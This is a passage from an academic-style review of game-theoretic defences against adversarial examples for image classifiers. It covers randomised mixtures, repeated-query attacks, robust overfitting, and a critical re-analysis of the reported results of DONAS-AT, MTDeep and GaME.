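The double-oracle algorithm can also keep its restricted game zero-sum, whatever losses the oracles use, if the entries in the meta-matrix are error rates. The surrogate then only makes the oracles less accurate, and a margin-based attack reduces the part of this inaccuracy that comes from optimizing the wrong objective.

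### Repeated attempts and visible draws

A mixture's adversarial risk is the chance of an error on a single attempt. Suppose a perturbation fools one of two equally likely classifiers, and the system makes a new draw for each query. An attacker who submits the same image five times succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 97%. In general, if a randomised classifier is right with probability $p$ on an input, the chance that it is right $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the networks and only has to see whether an attempt worked.

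In the three-point example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, five attempts raise the risk of the even mixture from 0.75 to 0.98. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, so mixing still helps a little. In other cases, mixing increases the risk. The two networks in the earlier example each have a risk of 0.5, and their even mixture has a risk of 0.4 because on 20% of inputs the attacker can fool either network but not both at once. If the attacker can fool only the first network on another 30% of inputs and only the second on a further 30%, the mixture's risk rises to 0.6 after two attempts and 0.78 after five, while the risk of either network alone stays at 0.5. After many attempts, the mixture's risk approaches the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool at least one member, which is never lower than the risk of the worst member.

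Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that uses the same noise every time. On CIFAR-10, the random version became less accurate with every repeated query, even with the recommended 100 copies per vote, while the fixed version's accuracy didn't change.

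A developer could likewise draw one network in advance and keep the choice secret, so that sending the same image again would achieve nothing. But if the attacker has a perturbation that fools each of the two networks, it can try both and will succeed by the second attempt. Repeated queries also help an attacker design the perturbation. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack that averages the answers to several identical queries succeeded against earlier randomised defences about 70% to 80% of the time. The paper's own defence varies its outputs more widely, which forces the attacker to average over more queries.

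An attacker who sees the draw before choosing a perturbation needs only one attempt to remove the benefit of mixing. The risk is then the average of the members' own adversarial risks, so the best member alone would do at least as well. This happens in the Stackelberg game of Gao and colleagues, where the classifier commits to one network and the attacker replies. In the three-point example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, revealing the draw raises the risk by $1/4$.

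On real images, hiding the random draw from the attacker can help the defender even more. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied a defence that adds random noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% when the attack averaged its gradients over many noise patterns, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the exact noise. Yuezhang and Wei count only the 23.7% as genuine robustness. Against an attacker who has one attempt and can't know the noise, however, the additional robustness up to 59.3% is also real, to the extent that no better attack on the average over noise patterns exists.

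Secrecy helps less if an attacker can practise on similar networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests an attacker who could change ten bytes in each malicious file. The changes evaded the detector 90% of the time when the attacker had the exact network, and 35% of the time when the attacker had only a version trained from a different random starting point. Someone with many malicious files may need only a few to get through.

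A mixture therefore helps most when failed attempts carry a large penalty. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from a success, loses $c$ from a failure, and succeeds with probability $q$. An attempt is worthwhile only if $q>(1-q)c$. At $q=1/2$, the penalty must be at least 1 to deter the attacker, but at $q=0.1$ a penalty of $1/9$ is enough. A bank that freezes an account after one suspicious cheque comes close to these conditions, but a public image filter that anyone can query without penalty does not.

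### Perturbations outside the set

The value of a game applies only to the perturbation set in its definition, and a different set can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose one classifier for the artificial data of Balcan and colleagues uses only the robust feature, which equals +1 or −1, and another adds up the 2,000 weak features. If the attacker can change every feature by 0.02, the first classifier is right 70% of the time and the second is always wrong. If the attacker can instead change a single feature by up to 2, it can flip the robust feature, so the first classifier is always wrong. The second is almost always right, because its total only drops from about 20 to 18.

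A developer who knows that both kinds of attack are possible can include both in the game. Each classifier alone then has a risk of 1. On the 70% of inputs where the robust feature is correct, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once, so an even mixture has a risk of 0.65. Including both attacks doesn't help against a third kind that nobody has thought of.

Yuezhang and Wei note that training against one attack usually makes a network less robust to other kinds of perturbations. Defences that purify images can also fail against perturbations outside their intended set. *TARO* (2026) includes tests against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes to an image and uses a measure of how similar two images look to people instead of a limit on how much each pixel can change. Under this attack, two standard versions of diffusion purification had a robust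 accuracy of 0.0% on CIFAR-10, whereas the same type of defence had kept 59.3% in Yuezhang and Wei's test with the usual budget and averaged gradients. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DiffBreak was also built specifically to defeat purification. Two other purification methods, including the one proposed in *TARO*, remained substantially more robust.

### From training images to new ones

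Developers solve the game on a finite set of training images, and its value there can be uninformative about the risk on new images. Suppose a coin flip decides the label of every image, and any two training images with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training image then has an adversarial risk of 0 on the training set, so the value of the game and the equilibrium gap are both 0. But every classifier has an expected risk of at least $1/2$ on new images, even without an attacker.

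The same problem occurs in a milder form when labels are real rather than random. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell as training continued, a pattern called robust overfitting. The lowest robust accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points between the best and the final network, while accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.5 points. With ten-step BETA-AT, robust accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

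Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of attacks that maximise the wrong loss, but their results support this for only one architecture and one dataset. The wrong loss can't fully explain the gap between training and test images, because the gap also appears in the coin-flip example, where both players count errors and the attack is exact. A developer can also avoid most of the drop in robust accuracy with less computation, by checking robust accuracy on validation images and keeping the best network.

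More training data can help too. Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine networks, several of which had been trained on extra images from a generative model, and the best had 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. These networks were also much larger than a ResNet-18, so data alone doesn't explain the difference from the roughly 45% in the table above.

In the double-oracle algorithm, overfitting affects the meta-matrix as well as the networks. If the developer fills in the matrix with error rates on training images, every network looks more robust than it is. The error rates are understated more for networks that overfit more, so the linear program can give those networks too much probability. Using error rates on separate validation images avoids this. Ten networks have only nine free probabilities, so a few thousand validation images are enough to keep overfitting at this stage small.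 The finished mixture still needs a test on images that were used neither to train the networks nor to fill in the matrix.

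## The experiment that applies double oracle to classifier architectures

The double-oracle proofs don't show how well the algorithm works when a training run and a gradient attack replace exact best responses. In *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried it on image classifiers. In their method, DONAS-AT, the classifier's oracle chooses the design of each new network as well as its weights. They report higher robust accuracy than earlier methods on three datasets. However, they changed several things at once, and their tests don't isolate the effect of the equilibrium.

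A few years earlier, Kai Wang proposed using double oracle for the zero-sum game between a learner and an attacker in *Adversarial Machine Learning with Double Oracle* (2019). *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) studied the attacker's side of this game for a given set of classifiers, and identified the attacker's best-response oracle as the main technical difficulty.

The direct forerunner is *DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which applies the double-oracle algorithm to generative adversarial networks. Oliehoek and colleagues had already run a version of the algorithm on GANs in 2018. Each entry in DO-GAN's meta-matrix is a loss estimated from a few batches of training images, and each player keeps about ten networks. On artificial data with eight clusters, an ordinary GAN produced points in six of them and DO-GAN in all eight. On CIFAR-10, DO-GAN improved the image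 quality of four GAN designs, as measured by FID, a distance between generated and real images. FID fell from 71.4 to 31.4 for the simplest design and from 24.8 to 16.6 for the best one. A second variant keeps only the last two networks per player and penalises changes to weights that mattered for the previous network. Because this variant discards almost the whole meta-matrix and still scored 16.1 with the best design, better images are weak evidence that the algorithm got close to an equilibrium.

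### Searching for an architecture

A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to an image and the way they are connected. Developers usually choose it by hand and train only the weights. Neural architecture search automates the choice. With eight possible operations at each of 14 positions, there are $8^{14}$, or about four trillion, different networks, which is too many to train separately.

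DONAS-AT uses a shortcut from a method called DARTS, which trains one large network that contains all the candidates. At each position, this supernet runs every candidate operation $o_k$ and takes a weighted average of the results:

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_k \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}}\;o_k(x)$$

The candidates can include convolutions of different sizes, pooling (which summarises neighbouring values) and passing the input on unchanged. The numbers $\alpha_k$ are the architecture parameters. If three operations have $\alpha_k$ values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the average are 67%, 24% and 9%. The average changes smoothly with $\alpha$, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture as it does the ordinary weights $w$.

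The search fits the two sets of parameters to different images:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha).$$

The weights minimise the loss on training images, and the architecture minimises the loss on separate validation images. If both used the same images, the search would favour architectures that memorise them well. Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the supernet to completion after every change to $\alpha$, so the search instead alternates between one gradient step on $w$ and one on $\alpha$.

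At the end, the search keeps the operation with the largest share at each position and removes the others. The final network computes something different from the supernet, since in the example above the two discarded operations supplied a third of the average. It therefore needs further training, and a low loss during the search doesn't guarantee a low loss afterwards.

AdvRush, which Jisoo Mok and colleagues published in 2021, adapts this search to robustness. After a warm-up phase, the architecture parameters minimise

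$$L_{\text{val}}+\gamma L_\lambda,$$

where $L_\lambda$ is larger if the loss surface around the inputs is more strongly curved. To see why curvature matters, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The last term is at most $\tfrac12\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Reducing the curvature limits how far an attacker can raise the loss beyond what the gradient predicts. It does not reduce the gradient term, so a network can have a very smooth loss surface and still be easy to fool. AdvRush therefore helps pick a promising architecture, but the network still needs adversarial training.

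Aung and colleagues set $\gamma=0.01$. Aung's doctoral thesis, *Solving Large-Scale Planning and Deep Learning Problems* (2022), includes the same experiment and gives more of the settings. According to the thesis, each search makes 60 passes over the data, with a warm-up of 50, so the smoothness term affects only the last ten.

A search like this returns one network and discards other candidates that did nearly as well. DONAS-AT repeats the search in every round and keeps several of the resulting networks.

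### One round of DONAS-AT

The table starts with one classifier, found by AdvRush, and one attack, which leaves every image unchanged. Each round adds one new classifier and one new attack. Let $p$ be the classifier's meta-strategy from the previous round, and let $q$ be the attacker's.

**The attacker's oracle** starts from $\delta=0$. At each step, it draws a classifier $\theta$ from $p$ and updates

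$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(\theta,x+\delta,y),\;-\varepsilon,\;\varepsilon\big).$$

The clipping keeps every pixel change between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The oracle takes $m=4$ such steps on each batch of images before moving to the next. Aung's thesis gives $\varepsilon$ as 4.0 without a unit. If $\varepsilon$ is measured on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, it is half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

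Two details make this a rather crude search. First, each step has the size of the full budget, so a pixel's change can only ever be $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$, whereas ordinary PGD takes smaller steps and can make finer adjustments. Second, each step follows the sign of one network's gradient. Over many draws, the gradients average to the gradient of the expected loss, but the average of their signs may point in a different direction. Suppose $p$ gives two networks probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their gradients for some pixel are 1 and −5. The average gradient is −0.8, so the attacker should make the pixel darker, but the oracle makes it brighter in 70% of its steps. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign would fix this, though it would require one gradient computation per network. Attacks on an averaged loss can also fail, as later re-tests of randomised classifiers show.

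**The classifier's oracle** starts a new supernet, runs the AdvRush search and reduces the result to one network. Aung and colleagues write that it searches against the perturbed images, but the search's loss functions in their pseudocode contain no perturbation. If the pseudocode is accurate, every round repeats the same search from a new random start, and the attacks found so far don't influence the architecture.

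They do influence the weights, through **fine-tuning**. For each batch, the training procedure draws a stored attack from $q$, adds its perturbations to the images and updates the weights with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \delta\sim q.$$

It repeats this $m$ times on each batch. In the first round, $q$ puts all its probability on the unchanged images, so the first new classifier gets no adversarial training. From the second round on, each new classifier trains on perturbations that the attacker computed for earlier classifiers.

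Ordinary adversarial training instead computes a new attack on the current weights before every update. Free adversarial training, the method that Aung and colleagues adapted for both players, does too. It is called free because one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for both the weights and the image. DONAS-AT assigns the weight and image updates to separate oracles that run at different times. As printed, it therefore loses both the shared backward pass and the fresh attacks.

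The algorithm then extends the meta-matrix, which holds the cross-entropy loss for each pair of a stored classifier and a stored attack. The same linear program as in DO-GAN computes the new meta-strategies. These are optimal for cross-entropy but may not be optimal for the error rate. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 40% of the attacked images with an average loss of 1.5, because it is very confident in its mistakes, and another is wrong on 50% with an average loss of 1.2. If this is the only attack in the matrix, the linear program gives all the probability to the second classifier, although it makes more errors.

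When a player has more strategies than a set limit, pruning removes those with the lowest probability. The algorithm then stops if neither of the newest strategies improves on the equilibrium payoff by more than 0.005.

### Which conditions of the convergence proof hold

The convergence theorem for continuous games, which Adam and colleagues proved, guarantees that the equilibrium gap eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. DONAS-AT meets some of its conditions:

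| Part of the algorithm | Condition in the proof | In DONAS-AT |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attacks | Closed and bounded set | Met |
| Possible classifiers | Closed and bounded set | Met if the weights have a fixed range |
| Payoff | Continuous in both players' choices | Met for cross-entropy, not for the error count |
| Attacker's oracle | Exact best response to $p$ | Not met |
| Classifier's oracle | Exact best response to $q$ | Not met |
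| Meta-matrix | Exact payoffs | Estimates of unknown accuracy |
| Linear program | Exact equilibrium of the restricted game | Met |
| Stored strategies | None ever removed | Not met |
| Stopping test | Compares new strategies with the mixture they respond to | Not met in the pseudocode |

The proof still works when the choice of classifier includes its architecture. There are finitely many architectures, so if each has a closed and bounded range of weights, the set of all classifiers is still compact. An attack on the CIFAR-10 training set consists of 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, pixel changes. Each lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the set of attacks is compact too.

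The approximate oracles are a bigger problem, because the true gap can exceed the measured one by up to the sum of the two oracles' errors. Nobody has measured these errors for DONAS-AT. The attacker's error could be large because of the coarse steps and random signs. The classifier's oracle also optimizes a slightly different objective from the one in the table, because it adds a smoothness term when it picks the architecture.

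The error in each meta-matrix entry depends on how many images are used to estimate it. DO-GAN used a few batches, but Aung and colleagues don't give a number for DONAS-AT. If the cross-entropy has a standard deviation of 1 across images, an estimate needs 40,000 images to reach a standard error of 0.005, the tolerance of the stopping test. Fewer images are enough if every entry uses the same ones, because much of the noise then cancels when the linear program compares entries.

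Aung and colleagues describe the pruned strategies as weakly dominated, but the rule depends only on their probabilities. Deleting strategies on this basis can make the algorithm cycle, as in the three-point example. The pseudocode in Aung's thesis also deletes more than the description suggests, because it removes every strategy that ties for the lowest probability. If a player has 11 classifiers, a limit of ten and an equilibrium that uses four of them, the other seven tie at zero probability and are all deleted. There is some evidence that a tight limit does harm. When Aung and colleagues lowered the limit in DO-GAN from ten networks to five, training failed to converge on the artificial data. With a limit of 15, it converged but took a long time.

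Fine-tuning may also remove strategies. In the GAN version of the new method, each round retrains all the stored generators. Aung and colleagues list classifiers, too, among the networks they fine-tune one after another, but the pseudocode for DONAS-AT updates a single network. If they did retrain the older classifiers, the earlier versions were lost.

The pseudocode also runs its stopping test too late, after the linear program has solved the game with the new strategies already in the table. At that point, no strategy in the table can beat the equilibrium, so a test for improvement would always end the algorithm after one round. In the three-point example, the first round adds the attack "left". The restricted game then has a risk of 1, and "left" achieves exactly 1 against $f_1$, which is no improvement. The algorithm would stop there, although the value of the full game is $1/2$. The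 actual program presumably uses the correct test, which compares each new strategy with the previous round's mixture, since one DO-GAN run lasted 288 rounds. The printed formula for the second player also seems to have the wrong sign.

### Robust accuracy on three datasets

Aung and colleagues tested DONAS-AT against FGSM and against PGD with 20 and 100 steps. Besides CIFAR-10, they used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The table gives robust accuracy in percent under FGSM, PGD-20 and PGD-100, in that order.

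| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.81 / 45.86 / 45.10 | 88.73 / 69.51 / 46.08 | 16.08 / 13.94 / 13.96 |
| RobNet-Large | 54.98 / 49.44 / 49.24 | 93.01 / 86.52 / 78.16 | 22.16 / 20.40 / 19.90 |
| RobNet-LargeV2 | 57.18 / 50.53 / 50.26 | – | – |
| RobNet-Free | 59.22 / 52.57 / 51.14 | 93.04 / 88.50 / 78.11 | 23.11 / 21.05 / 20.87 |
| AdvRush | 60.87 / 53.07 / 52.80 | 94.95 / 91.14 / 90.48 | 25.20 / 23.58 / 22.93 |
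| DONAS-AT | 62.31 / 59.57 / 57.20 | 95.91 / 91.40 / 91.83 | 28.11 / 26.30 / 24.10 |

RobNet, an earlier search method, samples architectures at random and trains each one adversarially. Most searches design one block of operations and repeat it throughout the network, but RobNet-Free allows the blocks to differ. Aung and colleagues copied the ResNet-18 and RobNet figures from earlier papers. They don't list AdvRush among the copied results or describe training an AdvRush network for the comparison, so it is unclear whether its figures are new.

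DONAS-AT has the highest figure in every column. On CIFAR-10, it beats AdvRush by 1.4 percentage points under FGSM, 6.5 points under PGD-20 and 4.4 points under PGD-100. The last two differences are too large to be explained by the choice of test images, because with 10,000 images each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The lead of 0.3 points on SVHN under PGD-20 could be noise. Aung and colleagues report one figure per test, without repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs.

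The comparison also requires that every method faced the same perturbation set. The article defines a budget $\varepsilon$ but doesn't give its value in the tests. The copied ResNet-18 figure of 45.9% nearly matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured for their network under PGD-20 with a budget of 8, which suggests that the older methods faced this budget. If DONAS-AT was tested with the 4.0 from its training settings, and that value is on the same scale, its attacker had half the budget. A smaller budget raises robust accuracy for any network, so this difference alone could explain the lead.

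### Signs that PGD had not finished

An attack with more steps should find more errors until it has found nearly all that it can. Against AdvRush on CIFAR-10, the attack seems to reach that point within 20 steps. Going from FGSM's single step to 20 steps lowers AdvRush's accuracy by 7.8 points, and the next 80 steps lower it by only 0.3. The same two increases lower DONAS-AT's accuracy by 2.7 and 2.4 points. The pattern is similar on TinyImageNet, where the extra 80 steps lower DONAS-AT's accuracy by 2.2 points and AdvRush's by 0.7, shrinking DONAS-AT's lead from 2.7 points to 1.2.

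So PGD was still lowering DONAS-AT's accuracy at some point after step 20, and more than 100 steps may lower it further. DONAS-AT's figure is therefore probably a looser upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack than AdvRush's. A stronger attack would have to lower DONAS-AT's accuracy by 4.4 points more than AdvRush's to erase the lead on CIFAR-10. This isn't implausible, since 80 more steps of PGD already reduced the lead by 2.1 points.

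PGD may have progressed slowly because the loss surface of the new networks is more uneven, which would make the gradient a poor guide over longer distances. Or the tested classifier may have drawn a new network at each step, so that successive gradients pointed in different directions. Either would make PGD less effective, but a successful perturbation could still exist. Running the attack for longer and from several starting points would help determine whether one does, as would using a margin-based attack or AutoAttack.

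On SVHN, DONAS-AT's accuracy rises under the longer attack, from 91.40% to 91.83%, which means the longer attack succeeded on about 110 fewer of the 26,032 test images. If an attack keeps the worst perturbation it has found, extra steps from the same starting point can't make it weaker against a fixed classifier. So either the two tests differed in some other way, such as their random starting points, or the attack returned its last perturbation instead of its best one. In either case, the lower figure is the one to use as an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it reduces the lead over AdvRush's 90.48% from 1.35 points to 0.92. An evaluator could get a tighter bound by counting an image as an error if either attack succeeded on it.

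ResNet-18 also gains 0.02 points on TinyImageNet when the attack gets longer, so small rises aren't unique to DONAS-AT. But on SVHN the extra steps lower the accuracy of the other networks, by 23 points for ResNet-18 and by 8 to 10 for the two RobNets. A 20-step attack can therefore miss many adversarial examples that a longer one finds.

### Missing measurements

The article's classifier figures already appear in Aung's thesis of August 2022. Aung and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* after two rounds of revision. It adds GAN experiments on faces and on defects in silicon wafers to the 2024 version, but no classifier experiments. The supplement covers only GANs.

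Neither the article nor the supplement reports an equilibrium gap for the classifiers. Even a measured gap would have been useful, because a large one would show that the algorithm had stopped too early. They also report no results for attacks stronger than PGD-100. They don't report accuracy on unaltered images either, so it is hard to tell whether DONAS-AT gained robustness by losing accuracy on those images.

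The article sets a general limit of ten strategies per player but doesn't say how many classifiers were left at the end of training. It is also unclear whether one classifier or several made the predictions in the tests. Aung and colleagues write that they attacked "the model", in the singular, but in the thesis Aung attributes the robustness to the "mixed-architecture", which suggests several networks.

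The meaning of the figures depends on whether Aung and colleagues tested one network or the mixture. If they tested one network, they used the double-oracle algorithm only to train it. The equilibrium guarantee applies to the mixture, not to its members, which can be much less robust on their own.

If they tested a mixture, the result depends on how PGD handled the random draw of a network. An attack that computes its gradients on one drawn network and is then tested on another is much weaker than an attack on all of them together. In Sharma's experiment, even undefended networks classified most images correctly when the perturbations were made for a different network. A mixture can therefore look robust against the weaker attack for reasons that have little to do with its training.

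Each stored attack is a list of changes to particular training images, so it isn't a strategy for new images. The meta-strategy $p$ is therefore at best optimal against those changes to those images, and a developer can't use the lists to compute the meta-matrix on separate validation images. Storing each attack as a rule, such as "run PGD against classifier 3", would solve both problems, but the developer would have to rerun the attack for each new set of images.

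The most useful missing experiment would run DONAS-AT without the meta-strategy. DONAS-AT differs from AdvRush in that it runs the search many times, trains more networks, uses a different form of adversarial training and may combine several networks in its predictions. Any of these differences could raise robust accuracy without an equilibrium.

Aung and colleagues did separate some of these effects for the GAN version. The table gives FID scores after fine-tuning. Every variant except the first has five generators.

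| Version | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator from an ordinary search | 10.87 | 26.98 | 15.10 |
| Five, trained independently | 10.62 | 28.88 | 15.21 |
| Five, each trained to cover what the earlier ones miss | 9.27 | 26.44 | 13.85 |
| The same, weighted by equilibrium probabilities | 9.06 | 26.13 | 12.36 |
| Full double-oracle version | 8.93 | 25.31 | 11.18 |

The third version uses a fixed formula, the harmonic mean, instead of equilibrium probabilities. It achieves about four fifths of the full version's improvement over a single generator on CIFAR-10, and about a third on the other two datasets, including STL-10, another collection of photographs. The game-theoretic parts therefore seem to help GANs, though how much varies a lot between datasets. Having more networks isn't enough by itself, since five independently trained generators did worse than one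 on two of the three datasets.

These results don't carry over to classifiers, because a generator has to cover the variety in the data, whereas a classifier has to withstand the worst perturbation of each image. But a similar comparison for classifiers would take little compute, since it needs no new training. One could take the classifiers that DONAS-AT has already produced and run the same strong attack on the mixture with probabilities $p$, the mixture with equal probabilities, and the most robust classifier alone.

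## Experiments that train or select a mixture by other means

Researchers have also built mixtures without the double-oracle loop, by solving the game for a single table of existing defences, training a few networks together, or adding networks one at a time. Some of them published the comparison that is missing for DONAS-AT. The mixtures usually beat their best member. Most of the gain comes from having several networks rather than from choosing the probabilities well.

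### Games on a fixed pool

The approach that needs the least computation uses existing classifiers instead of training new ones. A developer builds attacks against them, measures every classifier under every attack and solves the resulting table as a linear program. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) did this for image classifiers in *MTDeep*. They took the idea from moving target defence, a computer security practice of switching between systems so that an attacker doesn't know which one is running.

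Their first pool had three networks trained on MNIST: a convolutional network, a plain multilayer network and a recurrent one. They built an FGSM attack on each, with a budget of 0.3, and measured these error rates:

| | Attack on convolutional | Attack on multilayer | Attack on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Multilayer | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |

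The best mixture uses the convolutional network with probability 0.274, the multilayer network with 0.061 and the recurrent network with 0.665. Its error rate is about 71% under each of the three attacks. The worst-case error rate is 88% for the convolutional network alone and 75% for an equal mixture. All of these error rates are high because none of the networks had a defence and the attacks transferred well between them. Even the attack on the convolutional network fooled the other two on about 64% of images.

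Sengupta and colleagues also wanted the system to work well for ordinary users, so they chose the probabilities to maximise

$$\alpha\cdot(\text{accuracy under attack})+(1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{accuracy on unaltered images}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that an input comes from an attacker. They modelled this as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker learns the probabilities before choosing an attack. If $\alpha=0$, the solution is to use the most accurate network every time. If $\alpha=1$, the game is zero-sum and the solution is the equilibrium mixture above.

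The second pool consisted of six well-known networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack was a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. The equilibrium mixture kept 42% accuracy and gave no probability to two of the six networks.

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, built a larger table with stronger defences. Their method, GaME, had a pool of seven for CIFAR-10:

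- two that apply random transformations to the image before classifying it (BaRT-1 and BaRT-5)
- two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer
- two spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses
- one that runs an attack on a second network and classifies the altered image (Trash is Treasure).

The table has 49 attacks, each with a budget of about 8/255. Seven target a single defence each, and the other 42 target pairs of defences, two for each of the 21 pairs. The pair attack, MAGE, follows a weighted sum of the two defences' gradients. If a defence is random, MAGE averages its gradient over several draws. For each attack, Rathbun and colleagues used 800 perturbed images to fill in the table and another 200 to test the mixture, so they didn't use the test images to choose the probabilities.

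A defence's own robust accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to its place in the mixture:

| Defence | Lowest accuracy under any attack in the table | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 45% | 0.365 |
| Adversarially trained vision transformer | 28.5% | 0.035 |
| BaRT-5 | 17% | 0.236 |
| BaRT-1 | 2.5% | 0 |
| Trash is Treasure | 1.5% | 0 |
| Spiking network trained directly | 1% | 0.094 |
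| Spiking network converted from an ordinary one | 0% | 0.270 |

An attack aimed at the last network fools it on every image, but the defender still picks this network more than a quarter of the time at equilibrium. The network is useful because attacks on the other defences leave it correct on 55% to 82% of images, so the attacker has to target it some of the time. The equilibrium attacker uses only attacks aimed at two defences at once, and 62% of the time it picks one aimed at the two adversarially trained networks.

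### What the probabilities add

The published tables are enough to separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of solving the game. The next table shows the lowest accuracy under any attack in each pool. For *MTDeep*, the values for the equal mixtures and the exact equilibria can be calculated from the printed payoffs.

| Pool | Best single classifier | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
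| *MTDeep*, MNIST | 11.6% | 24.5% | 29.2% |
| *MTDeep*, ImageNet | 22.2% | 35.4% | 41.9% |
| GaME, CIFAR-10 | 45% | 51.6% | 56.4% |
| GaME, TinyImageNet | 11% | 18.3% | 22.4% |

An equal mixture gains 7 to 13 percentage points over the best single classifier, and weighting the classifiers by the equilibrium probabilities adds another 4 to 7. The second gain is less certain for GaME, because with 200 test images per attack, each figure has a standard error of up to 3.5 points.

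Mixing networks with equal probabilities can also do worse than using the best one alone. Sengupta and colleagues retrained their three MNIST networks on FGSM examples and gave the attacker a stronger, iterative attack as well. The convolutional network alone was then wrong at most 20% of the time, but an equal mixture would be wrong 23% of the time. They report an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep, which can't be right, since the best mixture is never worse than the best member. Calculated from their payoffs, the error rate should be 16%, with the convolutional network used 60% of the time and the multilayer network otherwise. None of these differences mean much, though, because they ran the iterative attack on only 20 images, so a single image changes the result by 5 percentage points.

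In their main results, Rathbun and colleagues report figures much higher than 56.4% because they give the defender more options. When the defender can draw a group of up to four defences and average their outputs, robust accuracy rises to 62.9%. They report this figure, rounded to 63%, alongside 96.2% accuracy on unaltered images, but the two numbers come from different mixtures. The mixture with 62.9% robust accuracy classifies 93.7% of unaltered images correctly.

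The headline gain of 37.3 points over the best single defence also depends on a detector, which rejects an image when labels tie for the most votes. Each rejected attack counts as a success for the defender. With detectors, robust accuracy is 82.3%, and accuracy on unaltered images falls to about 83%. An equal mixture of detectors reaches 71.2% robust accuracy, so the equilibrium probabilities account for 11 of the 37 points.

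### Attacks that are not in the table

The linear program finds the best mixture for the attacks in its table, apart from sampling error, but the developer doesn't know how well that mixture would do against other attacks. In double-oracle terms, the developer has solved one restricted game and never called an oracle. The value of that game is an estimate of the full game's value, but it provides neither an upper nor a lower bound.

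As in Sharma's experiment, the comparison favours the mixture because no attack in the table targets the mixture as a whole. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises this objection to drawing from three to six known networks.

GaME's pair attacks only partly address this objection, because its equilibrium mixture has five members. Rathbun and colleagues limited MAGE to pairs because larger groups take more computation and MAGE doesn't work well on them. When they used it to attack three undefended networks together, the group still classified 54.6% of the images correctly. Undefended networks normally have almost no robustness against a strong attack, so this result probably reflects a weakness of MAGE.

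Their detector experiments show that leaving a single attack out of an evaluation can make a weak detector look excellent. On TinyImageNet, a detector made of two undefended networks had a robust accuracy of 85.3% under MAGE, but 0% under a version of MAGE that pushes both networks towards the same wrong label.

An evaluator could get a tighter bound without new attacks by scoring each image under the stored perturbation that fools the mixture most often. Each column of the table applies one attack to all images, but a real attacker can choose the best attack for each image, and the adversarial risk in the equilibrium theorem allows this choice. Suppose one attack fools every network on half of the images, and another fools every network on the other half. Both columns would show 50% accuracy, although an attacker who picks the right attack for each image would reduce accuracy to 0%.

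### Training several networks together

Meunier and colleagues trained the members of a mixture jointly, so that the attack always targets the current mixture. For each batch of images, their algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one of the $L$ networks at random.
2. Attack the batch with PGD, using the gradient of the average loss over all $L$ networks, weighted by their probabilities $\lambda$.
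3. Update the chosen network on the perturbed images.

After every $50L$ batches, it holds the networks fixed and adjusts $\lambda$. With a single network, the procedure is ordinary adversarial training.

To adjust $\lambda$, they replace the worst perturbation of each image with a soft maximum over $m$ candidates $u_1,\dots,u_m$:

$$\alpha\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\lambda_k\,\ell(\theta_k,u_j)\Big)\Big)$$

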